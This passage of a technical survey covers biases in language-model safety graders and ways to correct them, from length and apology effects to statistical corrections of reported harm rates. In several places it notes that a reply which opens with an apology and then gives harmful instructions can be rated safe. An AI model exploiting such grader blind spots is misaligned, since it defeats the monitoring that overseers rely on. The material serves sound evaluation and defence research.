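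*Play Favorites* (2025) applied a similar regression to real scores. It measured how much graders favour answers from their own model family, using human scores as the reference, and then added a length term for each grader. The graders scored longer answers higher, but adding the term hardly changed the estimates of favouritism, so length didn't explain it.

### What comparisons alone can't show

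If a long answer beats a short one with log-odds of 1.0, it may be better by 1.0, or it may be better by 0.2 with a grader that adds 0.8 for length. Repeating the comparison doesn't distinguish these cases, and neither does comparing each answer with hundreds of others, because each answer has the same length in every comparison.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that verdicts alone cannot determine the length coefficient in any model that gives each answer its own quality score. For any number δ, adding δ × length to every answer's quality and subtracting δ from the length coefficient leaves every predicted probability unchanged. In 48 sets of real verdicts, they found that the data contained no information about the coefficient, even when they collected 26 times as many comparisons. Software will still print an estimate, but it comes from an assumption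 built into the statistical model, usually that quality and length are unrelated.

AlpacaEval's regression does get an estimate from the data, because it gives each model a single quality score, adjusted only for the difficulty of the instruction. It must instead assume that when a model writes more than usual compared with the baseline, its reply isn't also better than usual. If the new model in the worked example really was better on the 800 prompts where it wrote more, the table would look the same, but the correct win rate would be 57%.

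The damage from a wrong assumption depends on how closely length tracks quality. Xu, Zeng and colleagues built answers from true and false statements and added empty elaboration to some at random, so length was unrelated to quality. Graders then had to find the five best of 30 answers. For five cheap graders, correcting for elaboration raised the share of the best answers they found by 20 to 32 percentage points, including a rise from 56% to 76% for GPT-4o mini. Strong graders such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 already found all five without correction. On SummEval, where people tended to rate longer summaries higher, the same kind of correction lowered the share from 52% to 43%. In their simulations, the correction became harmful when the correlation between quality and the corrected feature passed about 0.45, though this threshold ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up.

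They propose a simple safeguard, which is to collect a few trusted labels and apply the correction only if it agrees with them at least as well as the raw ranking does. With ten or more labels, this rule never applied a harmful correction in their tests. But even with 40 labels, it applied the correction in only 59% of the cases where doing so would have helped.

### When the feature is evidence of safety

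Safety testing is close to the worst case for these methods, because refusals are mostly short and apologetic, while detailed harmful help is mostly long. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) counted the labels in WildGuardMix, a dataset used to train guard models. All 10,651 refusals among its 21,286 replies to harmful prompts are labelled "unharmful". In a second training set, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled harmful. A grader that relies on refusal wording will therefore nearly always be right on such data.

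Consider two models and a perfect grader, with no preference for apologies whatever.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that open with an apology | 80% | 40% |
| Harmful, among those replies | 1% | 1% |
| Harmful, among the other replies | 50% | 50% |
| Overall share harmful | 10.8% | 30.4% |
| Share after adjusting both to 60% apologies | 20.6% | 20.6% |

Model A is almost three times as safe because it refuses twice as often. A regression with terms for the tested model and for whether the response contains an apology finds no difference between the models, since their rates match both among responses with an apology and among those without one. The adjustment therefore removes a real difference in safety, even though there was no bias to correct.

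Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues describe length as an undesirable mediator, a route by which a model's identity affects the verdict but shouldn't. In a safety test, though, a model stays safe by refusing. They also acknowledge the simplifying assumption that one wants to compare the two models as if their replies were equally long. That is reasonable for two essays, but it makes little sense to ask how harmful a one-line refusal would be if it were as long as a synthesis recipe.

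Restricting the analysis to refusals removes only the crudest form of the problem. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) analyzed 998 refusals of 6 to 95 words. A grader gave 96.3% of them the safest score, and longer refusals tended to score as slightly more harmful (r = 0.208). The grader may penalize length itself, or longer refusals may reveal slightly more detail. The paper notes that it can't distinguish these explanations because it didn't vary length independently.

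### Edits that hold the meaning fixed

Paired edits avoid confusing quality with a feature such as length, because the two versions of a reply differ only in that feature. Xu, Zeng and colleagues wrote each answer in a terse and a verbose version. When a grader compares the two, their quality cancels out, leaving the grader's length preference and its slot preference. Swapping the order of the versions removes the slot preference. Of the designs they studied, only this one let the comparisons themselves determine the length coefficient.

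Paired edits and regression on ordinary replies can give very different weights for the same feature. Suppose a grader lowers the log-odds of "unsafe" by 2 whenever a reply opens with an apology. In the test set, almost every apologetic reply is a real refusal, and the plain replies are harmful. Typical log-odds are −7.0 for the apologetic replies and +1.2 for the plain ones, so the regression estimates the effect of an apology at −8.2. Adding an apology to otherwise unchanged texts gives the correct estimate, −2.

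| Reply | Content evidence | Grader's log-odds | Corrected with regression weight | Corrected with paired-edit weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, no apology | +1.2 | +1.2 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Harmful, with apology | +1.2 | −0.8 | +7.4 | +1.2 |
| Real refusal, with apology | −5.0 | −7.0 | +1.2 | −5.0 |

Both corrections catch the harmful reply that follows the apology. The regression weight also changes the verdict on every real refusal to "unsafe", while the paired-edit weight doesn't change any of them.

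This makes paired edits a much better basis for correction in safety testing, but they have problems too. The edit must not change the meaning, yet adding a sentence that apologises and refuses does change it, because the sentence makes a false claim about what follows. The effect of length also depends on what is added. GPT-4o mini preferred the answer with impressive-sounding elaboration in every pair of equal content that Xu, Zeng and colleagues showed it, but obvious padding counted against an answer. A weight estimated from one kind of lengthening could therefore have the wrong sign for another. The grader may also react more strongly to an apology on a borderline reply than on a blatant one, in which case no single weight would be right for both.

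There is little direct evidence on how well such a correction works for safety. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant used paired edits to measure the preferences of safety graders, then tried to reduce them with juries instead of subtracting the measured effect. Subtracting it requires label probabilities. An evaluator who can't get these from a closed grader could instead delete stock apologies before grading, though this may leave nothing to grade in a short refusal.

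### Correcting one group at a time

Human labels can also separate bias from evidence. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) introduces CaLLM, which treats each bias as poor calibration on an identifiable group of comparisons, such as those where the first answer is longer.

Suppose a grader is 80% confident in the first answer on each of 1,000 comparisons, and people prefer the first answer in 800 of them. The grader is calibrated on average, but people chose the first answer 70% of the time when it was the longer one and 90% of the time when it was the shorter one. The right correction lowers the grader's confidence to 70% when the first answer is longer and raises it to 90% when it is shorter. If people had chosen the first answer 80% of the time in both groups, no correction would be needed.

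Multicalibration is the requirement that these errors be small in many overlapping groups at once, at every level of confidence. CaLLM gets there in four steps:

1. Collect comparisons with human preferences and the grader's stated confidence in each.
2. Convert both answers into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text, and subtract one from the other.
3. Compress the difference to between 4 and 32 numbers.
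4. Give these numbers and the grader's confidence to an algorithm called MCGrad, which searches for groups where the confidence is wrong and adjusts it.

The evaluator can also name a group explicitly by adding a yes-or-no input for it. For a named group g, the paper proves that

remaining bias ≤ α × τ_g / P(g and confidence band)

taking the worst confidence band. Here α is the tolerance the algorithm achieves, and τ_g is a measure of the expected noise that grows with the size of the group. With α at 0.01 and a band that holds a quarter of the group, the bound is at most about 3 points for a group that makes up half of all comparisons, and about 14 points for one that makes up 2%. For groups that nobody names, the bound has extra terms for whatever the embeddings fail to capture, and the paper proves that these can't be eliminated in general.

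The experiments used Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model from Meta, as the grader. The table gives the largest calibration error among the length groups, in percent.

| Dataset | Comparisons | No correction | Length control | CaLLM | CaLLM, groups named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU (safety prompts) | 73,900 | 22.5 | 21.2 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Chatbot Arena | 53,800 | 16.2 | 13.2 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| PPE | 10,200 | 16.1 | 14.5 | 7.5 | 4.0 |
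| RewardBench | 3,000 | 13.1 | 7.6 | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| MT-Bench | 709 | 16.2 | 14.6 | 13.5 | 12.3 |

CaLLM beat an AlpacaEval-style length control on every dataset, usually by a wide margin. It also raised the grader's accuracy by 4.6 points on average, and from 63% to 69% on PKU. But it used four fifths of each dataset as labelled examples, or about 59,000 comparisons for PKU. On MT-Bench, where it had fewer than 600 labelled comparisons, it achieved little. An evaluator with a few hundred labels may do better to use them to correct the overall rate.

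Temperature scaling and Platt scaling used the same labels and reached only 64% accuracy on PKU, so labels alone don't explain the gains. But some of the improvement may have little to do with removing bias. The algorithm trains on a summary of both answers alongside tens of thousands of human choices, so it can partly learn what people prefer and override the grader.

For safety work, the choice of labels matters more than the algorithm. PKU records which of two replies people found safer and which they found more helpful, and the experiment used the helpfulness labels. When someone asks for something dangerous, the more helpful reply can be the more harmful one. The experiment therefore didn't test whether CaLLM improves safety verdicts, although an evaluator could fit it to safety labels.

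Such an evaluator would also have to search deliberately for rare cases. In WildGuardMix, no refusal has a harmful label, so a correction fitted to those labels would learn that refusals are always safe. The labels would give it no basis for changing a "safe" verdict on a reply that apologises and then gives the instructions.

### Detectors that ask the grader to reconsider

The last approach gives the grader feedback on its verdict instead of adjusting the numbers. In *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (NeurIPS 2025), Yang, Bao and colleagues trained a separate model to detect biased verdicts. The detector reads the question, the answers and the grader's choice, then writes an analysis that ends in "yes" or "no". If it finds a bias, the grader receives the analysis and decides again. This repeats until the detector finds no bias or a round limit is reached. The method works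 with closed graders and added about 1.5 seconds and a quarter of a cent per verdict.

The detector's training examples for length came from school maths problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution. The correct solution was cut down to its final answer, and a verdict counted as biased if the grader was right before the cut and wrong after it. The training set of about 1,670 written analyses also covered answer order, claims about what most people prefer, and emotional tone.

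An 8-billion-parameter detector raised accuracy on the shortened maths answers by an average of 37 points across eight graders. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 72% to 91%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 20% to 92%. These gains probably overstate how much bias the detector removed, because it is built on a reasoning model that can solve school maths, and its analysis may simply show the grader which answer is right. On the length tests from two outside benchmarks, the same detector raised average accuracy by only 1 and 2 points, while a 14-billion-parameter version raised it by 11 and 7 points.

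Yang and colleagues also trained a version that gives only a label. It did well on the original test, where the shorter answer was always correct, but its accuracy fell to zero on a second test they built, where the longer answer was always correct. It had learned to object to any choice of a long answer. The version that also writes an analysis still did well on the second test.

A safety detector could fail in the same way. If every apologetic reply in the training set goes on to give harmful instructions, the detector may learn to challenge every "safe" verdict on an apologetic reply, including the many that are correct. The training set also needs real refusals, preferably ones that open with the same sentence as the harmful replies. The published tests cover maths, science, chat and factual questions, so nobody yet knows how well such a detector would work on harmful replies.

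## How grader errors change reported safety rates

Evaluators can also use human labels to correct the overall reported rate of harm without changing any individual verdict. To do this, they need to know how a grader's errors affect that rate.

### From the true rate to the reported rate

A grader's flags include harmful replies that it catches and harmless ones that it flags by mistake. With TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates,

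reported rate = TPR × prevalence + FPR × (1 − prevalence)

Suppose 2% of a model's replies are harmful, and the grader has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05. Out of 1,000 replies, it flags 18 of the 20 harmful ones and 49 of the 980 harmless ones. The reported rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate.

The evaluator then decides that the grader leans towards "safe" and removes its label prior, which lowers the threshold for flagging. If the TPR rises to 0.97 and the FPR to 0.15, the reported rate rises to 16.6%, although the tested model has not changed. Per 1,000 replies, the grader catches 1.4 more harmful ones on average and raises 98 more false alarms.

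A false positive rate (FPR) of 5% is realistic for a good grader. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six graders with human labels on two datasets. The most accurate had FPRs of 5.8% and 3.9%. One of the weakest had an FPR of about 12% on the second dataset, as implied by its published precision and F1.

Grader errors can make the reported rate of harmful replies too high or too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that misses and false alarms cancel out when the prevalence of harmful replies equals FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR). Below that point the reported rate is too high, and above it the rate is too low. In the example, the point is 33% before the prior correction and 83% after it. On a test where a third of the replies are harmful, the uncorrected grader would report the correct rate, while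 the corrected one would report 42%.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

An evaluator who knows both error rates can solve the formula for prevalence. Rearranging it gives

reported rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × prevalence

and therefore

prevalence = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for language model graders. In the example, it recovers the true rate of 2% both before the prior correction, (0.067 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.02, and after it, (0.1664 − 0.15) / 0.82 = 0.02.

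In practice, evaluators have to estimate the error rates from replies that people have labelled. At low prevalence, the corrected estimate depends almost entirely on the false positive rate. If evaluators estimate the uncorrected grader's FPR as 0.04 instead of 0.05, the estimated prevalence is 3.1%. If they estimate its TPR as 0.80 instead of 0.90, the estimated prevalence is 2.3%, much closer to the true value. Lee and colleagues therefore advise labelling unequal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. In this case, their rule gives about ten harmless replies for every harmful one.

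With too few labels, the correction can give impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to a grader that checked whether recommended items exist in a catalogue. For the film catalogue, the human labels included only three recommendations that weren't in it, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. An evaluator who rounds a negative rate up to zero could report a perfectly safe model because of a poor estimate of the FPR.

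### Prediction-powered estimates

Prediction-powered inference uses the labelled sample to measure how much the grader's rate exceeds the human one, then subtracts the excess:

prevalence = reported rate − (grader's rate in the sample − human rate in the sample)

Suppose people label 400 randomly chosen replies and find 8 harmful ones, while the grader flags 27. The grader overcounts by 19 in 400, or 4.75 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 6.7% − 4.75% = 1.95%.

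A tuned version, known as PPI++, also decides how much weight the grader deserves:

prevalence = human rate in the sample + λ × (reported rate − grader's rate in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the basic version, and setting it to 0 ignores the grader. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the λ that gives the most precise estimate. For the example grader, with 10,000 graded replies and 400 random human labels, this λ is about 0.26 before the prior correction and about 0.11 after it.

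They also prove that, in large samples, the basic prediction-powered estimate is more precise than Rogan-Gladen for any imperfect grader that does better than chance, and that the tuned version is at least as precise as either. The table shows the margin of error, in percentage points, of a 95% interval around the example's true rate of 2%, calculated with their variance formulas. The figures are approximate because a random sample of 400 would contain only about eight harmful replies.

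| Estimate | Before prior correction | After prior correction |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| Prediction-powered, basic | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Only the tuned estimate is better than using human labels alone, and the improvement is small. When harm is this rare, even a fairly good grader adds little to 400 human labels. If half of the replies were harmful, the grader would be much more useful. Before the prior correction, the tuned estimate would reduce the margin of error from 4.9 points with human labels alone to 2.7.

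Lee and colleagues worked out when Rogan-Gladen is more precise than human labels alone. A grader that is equally accurate on harmful and harmless replies must be more than 85% accurate even at a prevalence of 50%, and by the same formula more than 98% accurate at a prevalence of 2%. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough at any prevalence. Chen and colleagues found a similar weakness when estimating win rates between pairs of chat models. With human votes for a tenth of the comparisons, the 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with the tuned estimate and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen.

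Rogan-Gladen works better than the basic prediction-powered estimate when the share of harmful replies differs between the labelled sample and the test. This is common because evaluators often add harmful replies to the sample to get enough of them. Suppose the sample has 200 harmful and 200 harmless replies, and the uncorrected grader flags 180 of the harmful ones and 10 of the harmless ones. The grader's rate is then 47.5%, which is 2.5 points below the human rate of 50%. The basic prediction-powered estimate would add those 2.5 points to the reported 6.7% and arrive at 9.2%. Rogan-Gladen still gives 2%, because it uses the grader's separate error rates for harmful and harmless replies.

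Multiplying the reported rate by the grader's precision also fails when that precision is measured on a balanced sample. Precision is 95% in the balanced sample, which gives an estimate of 6.3%, but only 27% in the test itself. Evaluators who know each reply's probability of entering the sample can correct the prediction-powered estimate by weighting each reply by the inverse of that probability.

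### Weak, silent and mismatched graders

Rogan-Gladen divides by the difference between the TPR and the FPR, so it becomes unstable when a grader barely distinguishes harmful replies from harmless ones. If the TPR is 0.30 and the FPR is 0.25, a one-point error in the estimated FPR can move the result by about 20 points. The tuned prediction-powered estimate is more stable because λ shrinks towards zero, so the estimate relies mainly on the human labels. In simulations by Chen and colleagues with a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.4, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the tuned ones.

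Correcting the reported rate doesn't help when a grader flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied the automatic quality gate of an agent that takes food and drink orders. The gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, although human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. When the reported rate is zero, Rogan-Gladen can't return an estimate above zero, and the basic prediction-powered estimate equals the rate from the human labels in the sample. Evaluators have the same problem with safety graders that never use the "comply" label.

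The judge behind the gate recorded a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the gate was not connected to the judge's notes or quality scores, so its failure had little to do with poor detection. An evaluator who sees a rate of zero should therefore check the grader's raw output before concluding that it detected nothing.

The correction also fails if the labelled sample and the full test go through different graders. Suppose an evaluator measures the error rates, then removes the grader's label prior and grades the full test. The Rogan-Gladen estimate would combine the new reported rate with the old error rates and come to (0.1664 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 13.7%. The prediction-powered estimate would be about 12%. Fiedler (2026) notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that an evaluator can change the grader without collecting new human labels, as long as the new grader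 also grades the replies that people have already labelled.

Batch correction makes it easy to grade the labelled sample and the rest of the test with different thresholds, because the threshold depends on the batch average. This happens if the evaluator recomputes the average on the labelled sample, especially when the sample contains extra harmful replies. The evaluator should apply the threshold from the full test to both.

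### Comparing models with different error rates

A grader with the same overall accuracy on two models can still make one look less safe. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both systems truly produce harmful replies half of the time and the grader is right about 80% of the replies from each. The reported attack success rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply the following error rates:

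| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Reported rate | 46% | 60% |
| Rogan-Gladen with pooled error rates | 38% | 62% |
| Rogan-Gladen with separate error rates | 50% | 50% |

In the row for pooled error rates, the evaluator estimates one TPR (0.83) and one FPR (0.23) from a mixed sample. The correction divides the false gap between the systems by the difference between these rates, 0.6, which widens the gap from 14 points to 23. Removing the gap requires separate error rates for each system.

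Such differences can arise even if the grader treats every reply consistently. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.5% of plain refusals and 10% of harmless replies that discuss a dangerous subject. Its FPR is then about 1.5% for a model whose harmless replies are 90% refusals, and 5.3% for one whose harmless replies are 50% refusals. The Rogan-Gladen correction remains valid when prevalence changes, but not when the harmless replies become harder or easier to judge. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which graders often misjudged a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, although such false positives were rare for other models. They recommend reporting the grader's performance separately for each tested system and each jailbreaking method.

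Changing the prompt given to the tested model can have a similar effect. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, Afrasyab (2026) had four models answer 300 medical questions each, once with a standard prompt and once with instructions to check whether the information was sufficient. The grader rated 49.3% of the standard answers as unsafely overconfident, and 24.7% of those given with the instructions. Clinicians who reviewed samples of the answers found that the grader caught every unsafe answer but also flagged 45% of the safe ones.

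With those error rates, the Rogan-Gladen correction estimates that 8% of answers were unsafe with the standard prompt and −37% with the instructions. A grader that wrongly flags 45% of safe answers can't flag only 24.7% of all answers, so its false positive rate must have been lower for the answers with the instructions than in the clinicians' samples, some of which deliberately overrepresented disputed or difficult cases. The improvement is better supported than its size, because a second grader, Claude Sonnet 5, also flagged fewer answers as unsafe with the instructions, but its results showed a reduction of 13.1 points instead of 24.7.

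Fiedler shows that using the same grader error rates for two models can reverse their ranking. The experiment used biology questions with known answers, on which Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One grader, Mistral Large, was poor at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its TPR exceeded its FPR by only 0.09 for Gemma, compared with 0.38 for Qwen.

| Estimate | Gemma's lead, in points | 95% interval |
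|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction was worse than no correction, and its interval did not reveal the problem. The tuned estimate had the right sign but overstated Gemma's lead. Fiedler recommends reporting the difference between the true positive rate and false positive rate for each model, with its uncertainty, and making weaker claims when this difference is small or varies between models.

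Grader error rates don't always differ across conditions. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) checked a safety grader against human labels and found its reliability stable across different forms of the same requests, including foreign-language versions. But small samples can't establish that error rates are equal. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found precision between 0.01 and 0.89 across data recipes, with each estimate based on few flagged items. The audit detected no dependence on the recipe, but the paper notes that this is not evidence of equal errors. Precision is also a poor measure for comparing error rates because it changes with prevalence even when the TPR and FPR stay the same.

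### False positives over repeated attempts

Many safety tests allow several attempts at each request and count the request as a success if the grader flags any of the replies. More attempts give the model more chances to produce a harmful reply, but they also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the formula for independent errors. If the grader wrongly flags a share f of harmless replies, the chance of at least one false flag in K attempts is

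1 − (1 − f)^K

If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 39.5% in 50 attempts and 63% in 100. When one flagged response counts as a successful attack, a model that never gave harmful help would have a reported attack success rate of 63% after 100 attempts. If a prior correction raised the grader's false positive rate to 3%, the reported rate would be 95%.

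A grader's errors on the same request are probably not independent, since a grader that misreads one reply may misread similar ones. In the extreme case, the grader always flags replies to 1% of the requests and never flags the others. The reported rate then stays at 1% however many attempts the test allows. The per-reply FPR alone isn't enough to predict where between 1% and 63% the reported rate will fall in a real test.

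Evaluators therefore need to measure errors in the unit they report. For a per-request rate, people should check a sample of requests and decide whether any reply to each one was harmful. Subtracting a per-reply FPR of 1% from a per-request rate of 63% would leave almost all of the error. Zhang and colleagues raise the same issue about their ordering agent. The gate caught 2 of 9 recurring failure patterns in one batch, but that share can't be used as its TPR for individual turns.

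Repeated attempts also affect comparisons between jailbreaking methods. In the example that *A Coin Flip for Safety* highlights, the method with the highest reported success rate had the lowest once the researchers multiplied each rate by the grader's precision. That method can make up to 10,000 attempts per request, so even a rare grading error has many chances to occur. By the paper's counts, people judged only 1,437 of 6,642 flagged replies harmful across all methods, or 22%. (The text prints 78% for the harmful replies and 22% for the harmless ones, but the counts fit its statement that the lowest harm scores were the most common.)

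This is good evidence that false positives produced much of the method's reported success, but weaker evidence that the method really is the least effective. People labelled only replies that a grader had flagged, so nobody measured how many harmful replies it missed, and the labels can't be used to calculate the TPR and FPR required for the Rogan-Gladen correction. Multiplying by precision also assumes that each successful request has only one flagged reply. A request with several flagged replies is more likely to have at least one that is harmful. The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies per request before counting a success.

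### Whether to remove the prior as well

An evaluator who only wants an unbiased rate doesn't need to remove the label prior first. In the example, Rogan-Gladen recovers 2% with or without the prior correction, and so does a prediction-powered estimate from a random sample. But removing the prior affects the precision of the estimate.

The loss of precision can change a decision. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, test whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. They first convert the limit into the rate that the grader would report at that point:

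FPR + (TPR − FPR) × limit

They then lower this figure to allow for sampling error and uncertainty in the error rates. Suppose the limit is 5% and the evaluator again has 10,000 graded replies and 400 human labels. Before the prior correction, the converted limit is 9.3%. The allowance lowers it to 7.3% for a 5% risk of passing an unsafe model, so the model passes with a reported rate of 6.7%. After the prior correction, which was meant to make the grader fairer, the converted limit is 19.1%. The allowance lowers it to 16.2%, so the same model, with the same human labels, fails with a reported rate of 16.6%.

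Moving the threshold is worthwhile when a grader can tell harmful replies from harmless ones but leans so strongly towards "safe" that it flags very few. Suppose 20% of replies are harmful, and the grader flags only 10% of the harmful ones and 0.1% of the harmless ones. With 400 human labels, the tuned estimate has a margin of 3.8 points, compared with 3.9 for the labels alone. If the grader flags 80% of the harmful replies and only 2% of the harmless ones at a lower threshold, the margin falls to 2.3 points. Developers can find such a threshold directly from human labels, whereas testing the grader on a blank input doesn't show how many false alarms a threshold would cause.

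If the grader provides probabilities, evaluators can avoid choosing a threshold. Chen and colleagues describe a version of the estimate that uses the labelled sample to learn how often replies with a given score are truly harmful, then averages these rates over the full test. Removing the grader's label prior adds the same constant to every log-odds, which doesn't change which replies share a score, so a sufficiently flexible fit gives the same result whether or not evaluators remove the prior first.

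A corrected rate doesn't show which replies are harmful. Developers who use a grader to block replies, or to decide which ones people should read, still depend on its individual verdicts and need a suitable threshold for them.

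## Whether a corrected grader tracks harm better

Researchers usually test a grader by changing something irrelevant, such as the order of two answers or the length of a reply, and checking that the verdict stays the same. Chen and colleagues, in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, argue that the test should also check that the verdict changes when the thing the grader is supposed to measure changes.

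### Stability and sensitivity

For a safety grader, rewording a refusal should make no difference, but adding the missing step to a vague set of instructions should change "safe" to "unsafe". Chen and colleagues give each condition its own score:

stability = share of meaning-preserving edits after which the verdict stays the same

sensitivity = share of meaning-changing edits after which the verdict changes

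A grader that always returns "safe" has a perfect stability of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, because no edit changes its verdict. A grader that changes its verdict after every edit, however trivial, has a stability of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. The paper proves that every combination of the two scores is possible, so high stability is not evidence of how sensitive a grader is. It also advises against averaging the two scores, since both of these useless graders would get 0.5.

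The researchers measured the two scores on scientific overclaiming, which means saying more than the evidence supports. Some edits changed the claim, for example by turning "some" into "all", widening the population or deleting a hedge. Others changed only formatting, tone or word order. Three annotators compared each pair of sentences without knowing which was edited, and an edit was kept only if most of them agreed it had the intended effect. This left 246 of 288 claim-changing edits and 96 of 190 meaning-preserving ones. Both kinds of edit that added words were excluded because the annotators didn't agree well enough on whether the longer sentence made the same claim.

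The researchers used a cut-off to turn each grader's numerical score into a binary verdict. They chose a cut-off for each grader that kept its stability at 0.90 or higher.

| Grader | Stability | Sensitivity | Distinct cut-offs available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 9 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 6 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 4 |
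| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 9 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 6 |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 | |

On average, the graders missed about two thirds of the changes that should have altered their verdicts. Some of these misses come from the cut-off, because a grader can give the stronger claim a worse score and still leave both sentences on the same side of it. GLM-4.7-Flash used so few different scores that only two cut-offs were possible.

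These figures don't apply to safety graders, since a deleted hedge is probably harder to notice than an added synthesis step, but they show that graders can look very reliable in the usual tests and still miss most of what they should detect. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) reports a similar result from a 102-item study, which passed every test that used identical answers but failed both strict tests of whether the verdicts were useful.

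### What moving the threshold does

Removing a label prior can raise sensitivity and lower stability at the same time. Suppose a grader has an offset of −2 and sees two pairs of replies:

| Edit | Log-odds of "unsafe" | Verdicts before correction | Log-odds after correction | Verdicts after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a harmful step | −3.0 to −1.0 | safe, safe | −1.0 to +1.0 | safe, unsafe |
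| Rewords a harmless reply | −2.3 to −1.8 | safe, safe | −0.3 to +0.2 | safe, unsafe |

The corrected grader detects the harmful step, but it also reacts to the rewording. An evaluator would conclude that the correction made the grader worse if they measured only stability, or better if they measured only sensitivity.

Chen and colleagues therefore compare graders at matched levels of stability. By that standard, corrections that depend on the text, such as an adjustment for an opening apology, can improve a two-label grader, but removing the label prior can't, since it only moves the threshold.

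### When surface form predicts the labels

Comparing a grader with human labels can give a misleading picture of whether a correction helped. If the labels in a test set happen to follow surface features, a biased grader can agree with them more often than an unbiased one.

Chen and colleagues checked five public datasets for this problem by training simple predictors that saw only features such as length, punctuation, formatting and character patterns. Four of the datasets consist of comparisons, where guessing would match 50% of the labels. The predictors matched 54.7% in RM-Bench, 62.4% in both RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and 67.4% in MT-Bench. The paper's summary gives a range of 55% to 67% for all five datasets, but the fifth, HelpSteer2, contains ratings of single answers and has no such figure.

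RewardBench limits the length of preferred answers to try to remove length as a cue, but as a result the shorter answer is the right one in 59.7% of pairs. Suppose a grader can recognise the better answer in 40 of 100 pairs and has to guess in the other 60. If it guesses at random, it gets about 70 right. If it always guesses the shorter answer, and that is right in 59.7% of those pairs too, it gets about 76. Correcting its preference for short answers would then lower its agreement with the labels by about six points without changing its ability to recognise the better answer.

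RM-Bench is the least affected of the four because it presents every pair in three styles. The cues also seem to differ between sets. In the two cases where the researchers could test a surface predictor on a second set, it did much worse there than on the set it was trained on. Evaluators therefore need to run this check on the set they use.

Surface cues can also predict the labels in safety datasets. In WildGuardMix, no refusal of a harmful prompt is labeled harmful, so a grader that marks every refusal as harmless already matches the labels on those replies. Correcting that preference can't raise its agreement on them and may lower it.

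In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier that only counts words and short phrases. It separated harmful prompts from ordinary ones with 84% to 100% accuracy, depending on the datasets. A grader that does well on such a set may therefore be recognising little more than vocabulary, although vocabulary partly reflects content, since a request for a bomb will usually mention a bomb.

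### Order averaging against human labels

Averaging over both orders cancels a constant slot preference, but it doesn't always make verdicts more accurate. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 open-weight graders on eight sets of comparisons with human labels. The table shows average accuracy on six of those sets. The first column of figures is for a rule that uses only the answers' length, and the last is for a probe, a small classifier trained on the graders' internal activations.

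| Test set | Length-only rule | Single verdict | Order average | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 0.620 | 0.684 | 0.907 |
| LLMBar (adversarial) | 0.80 | 0.483 | 0.456 | 0.846 |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 0.626 | 0.697 | 0.756 |
| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 0.516 | 0.545 | 0.548 |
| PKU (safety preferences) | 0.51 | 0.564 | 0.608 | 0.647 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 0.551 | 0.582 | 0.555 |

Order averaging raised accuracy on seven of the eight sets but lowered it from 0.483 to 0.456 on LLMBar's adversarial part, where the better-looking answer is deliberately the worse one. Accuracy fell there because the graders' position bias had been partly hiding their length bias.

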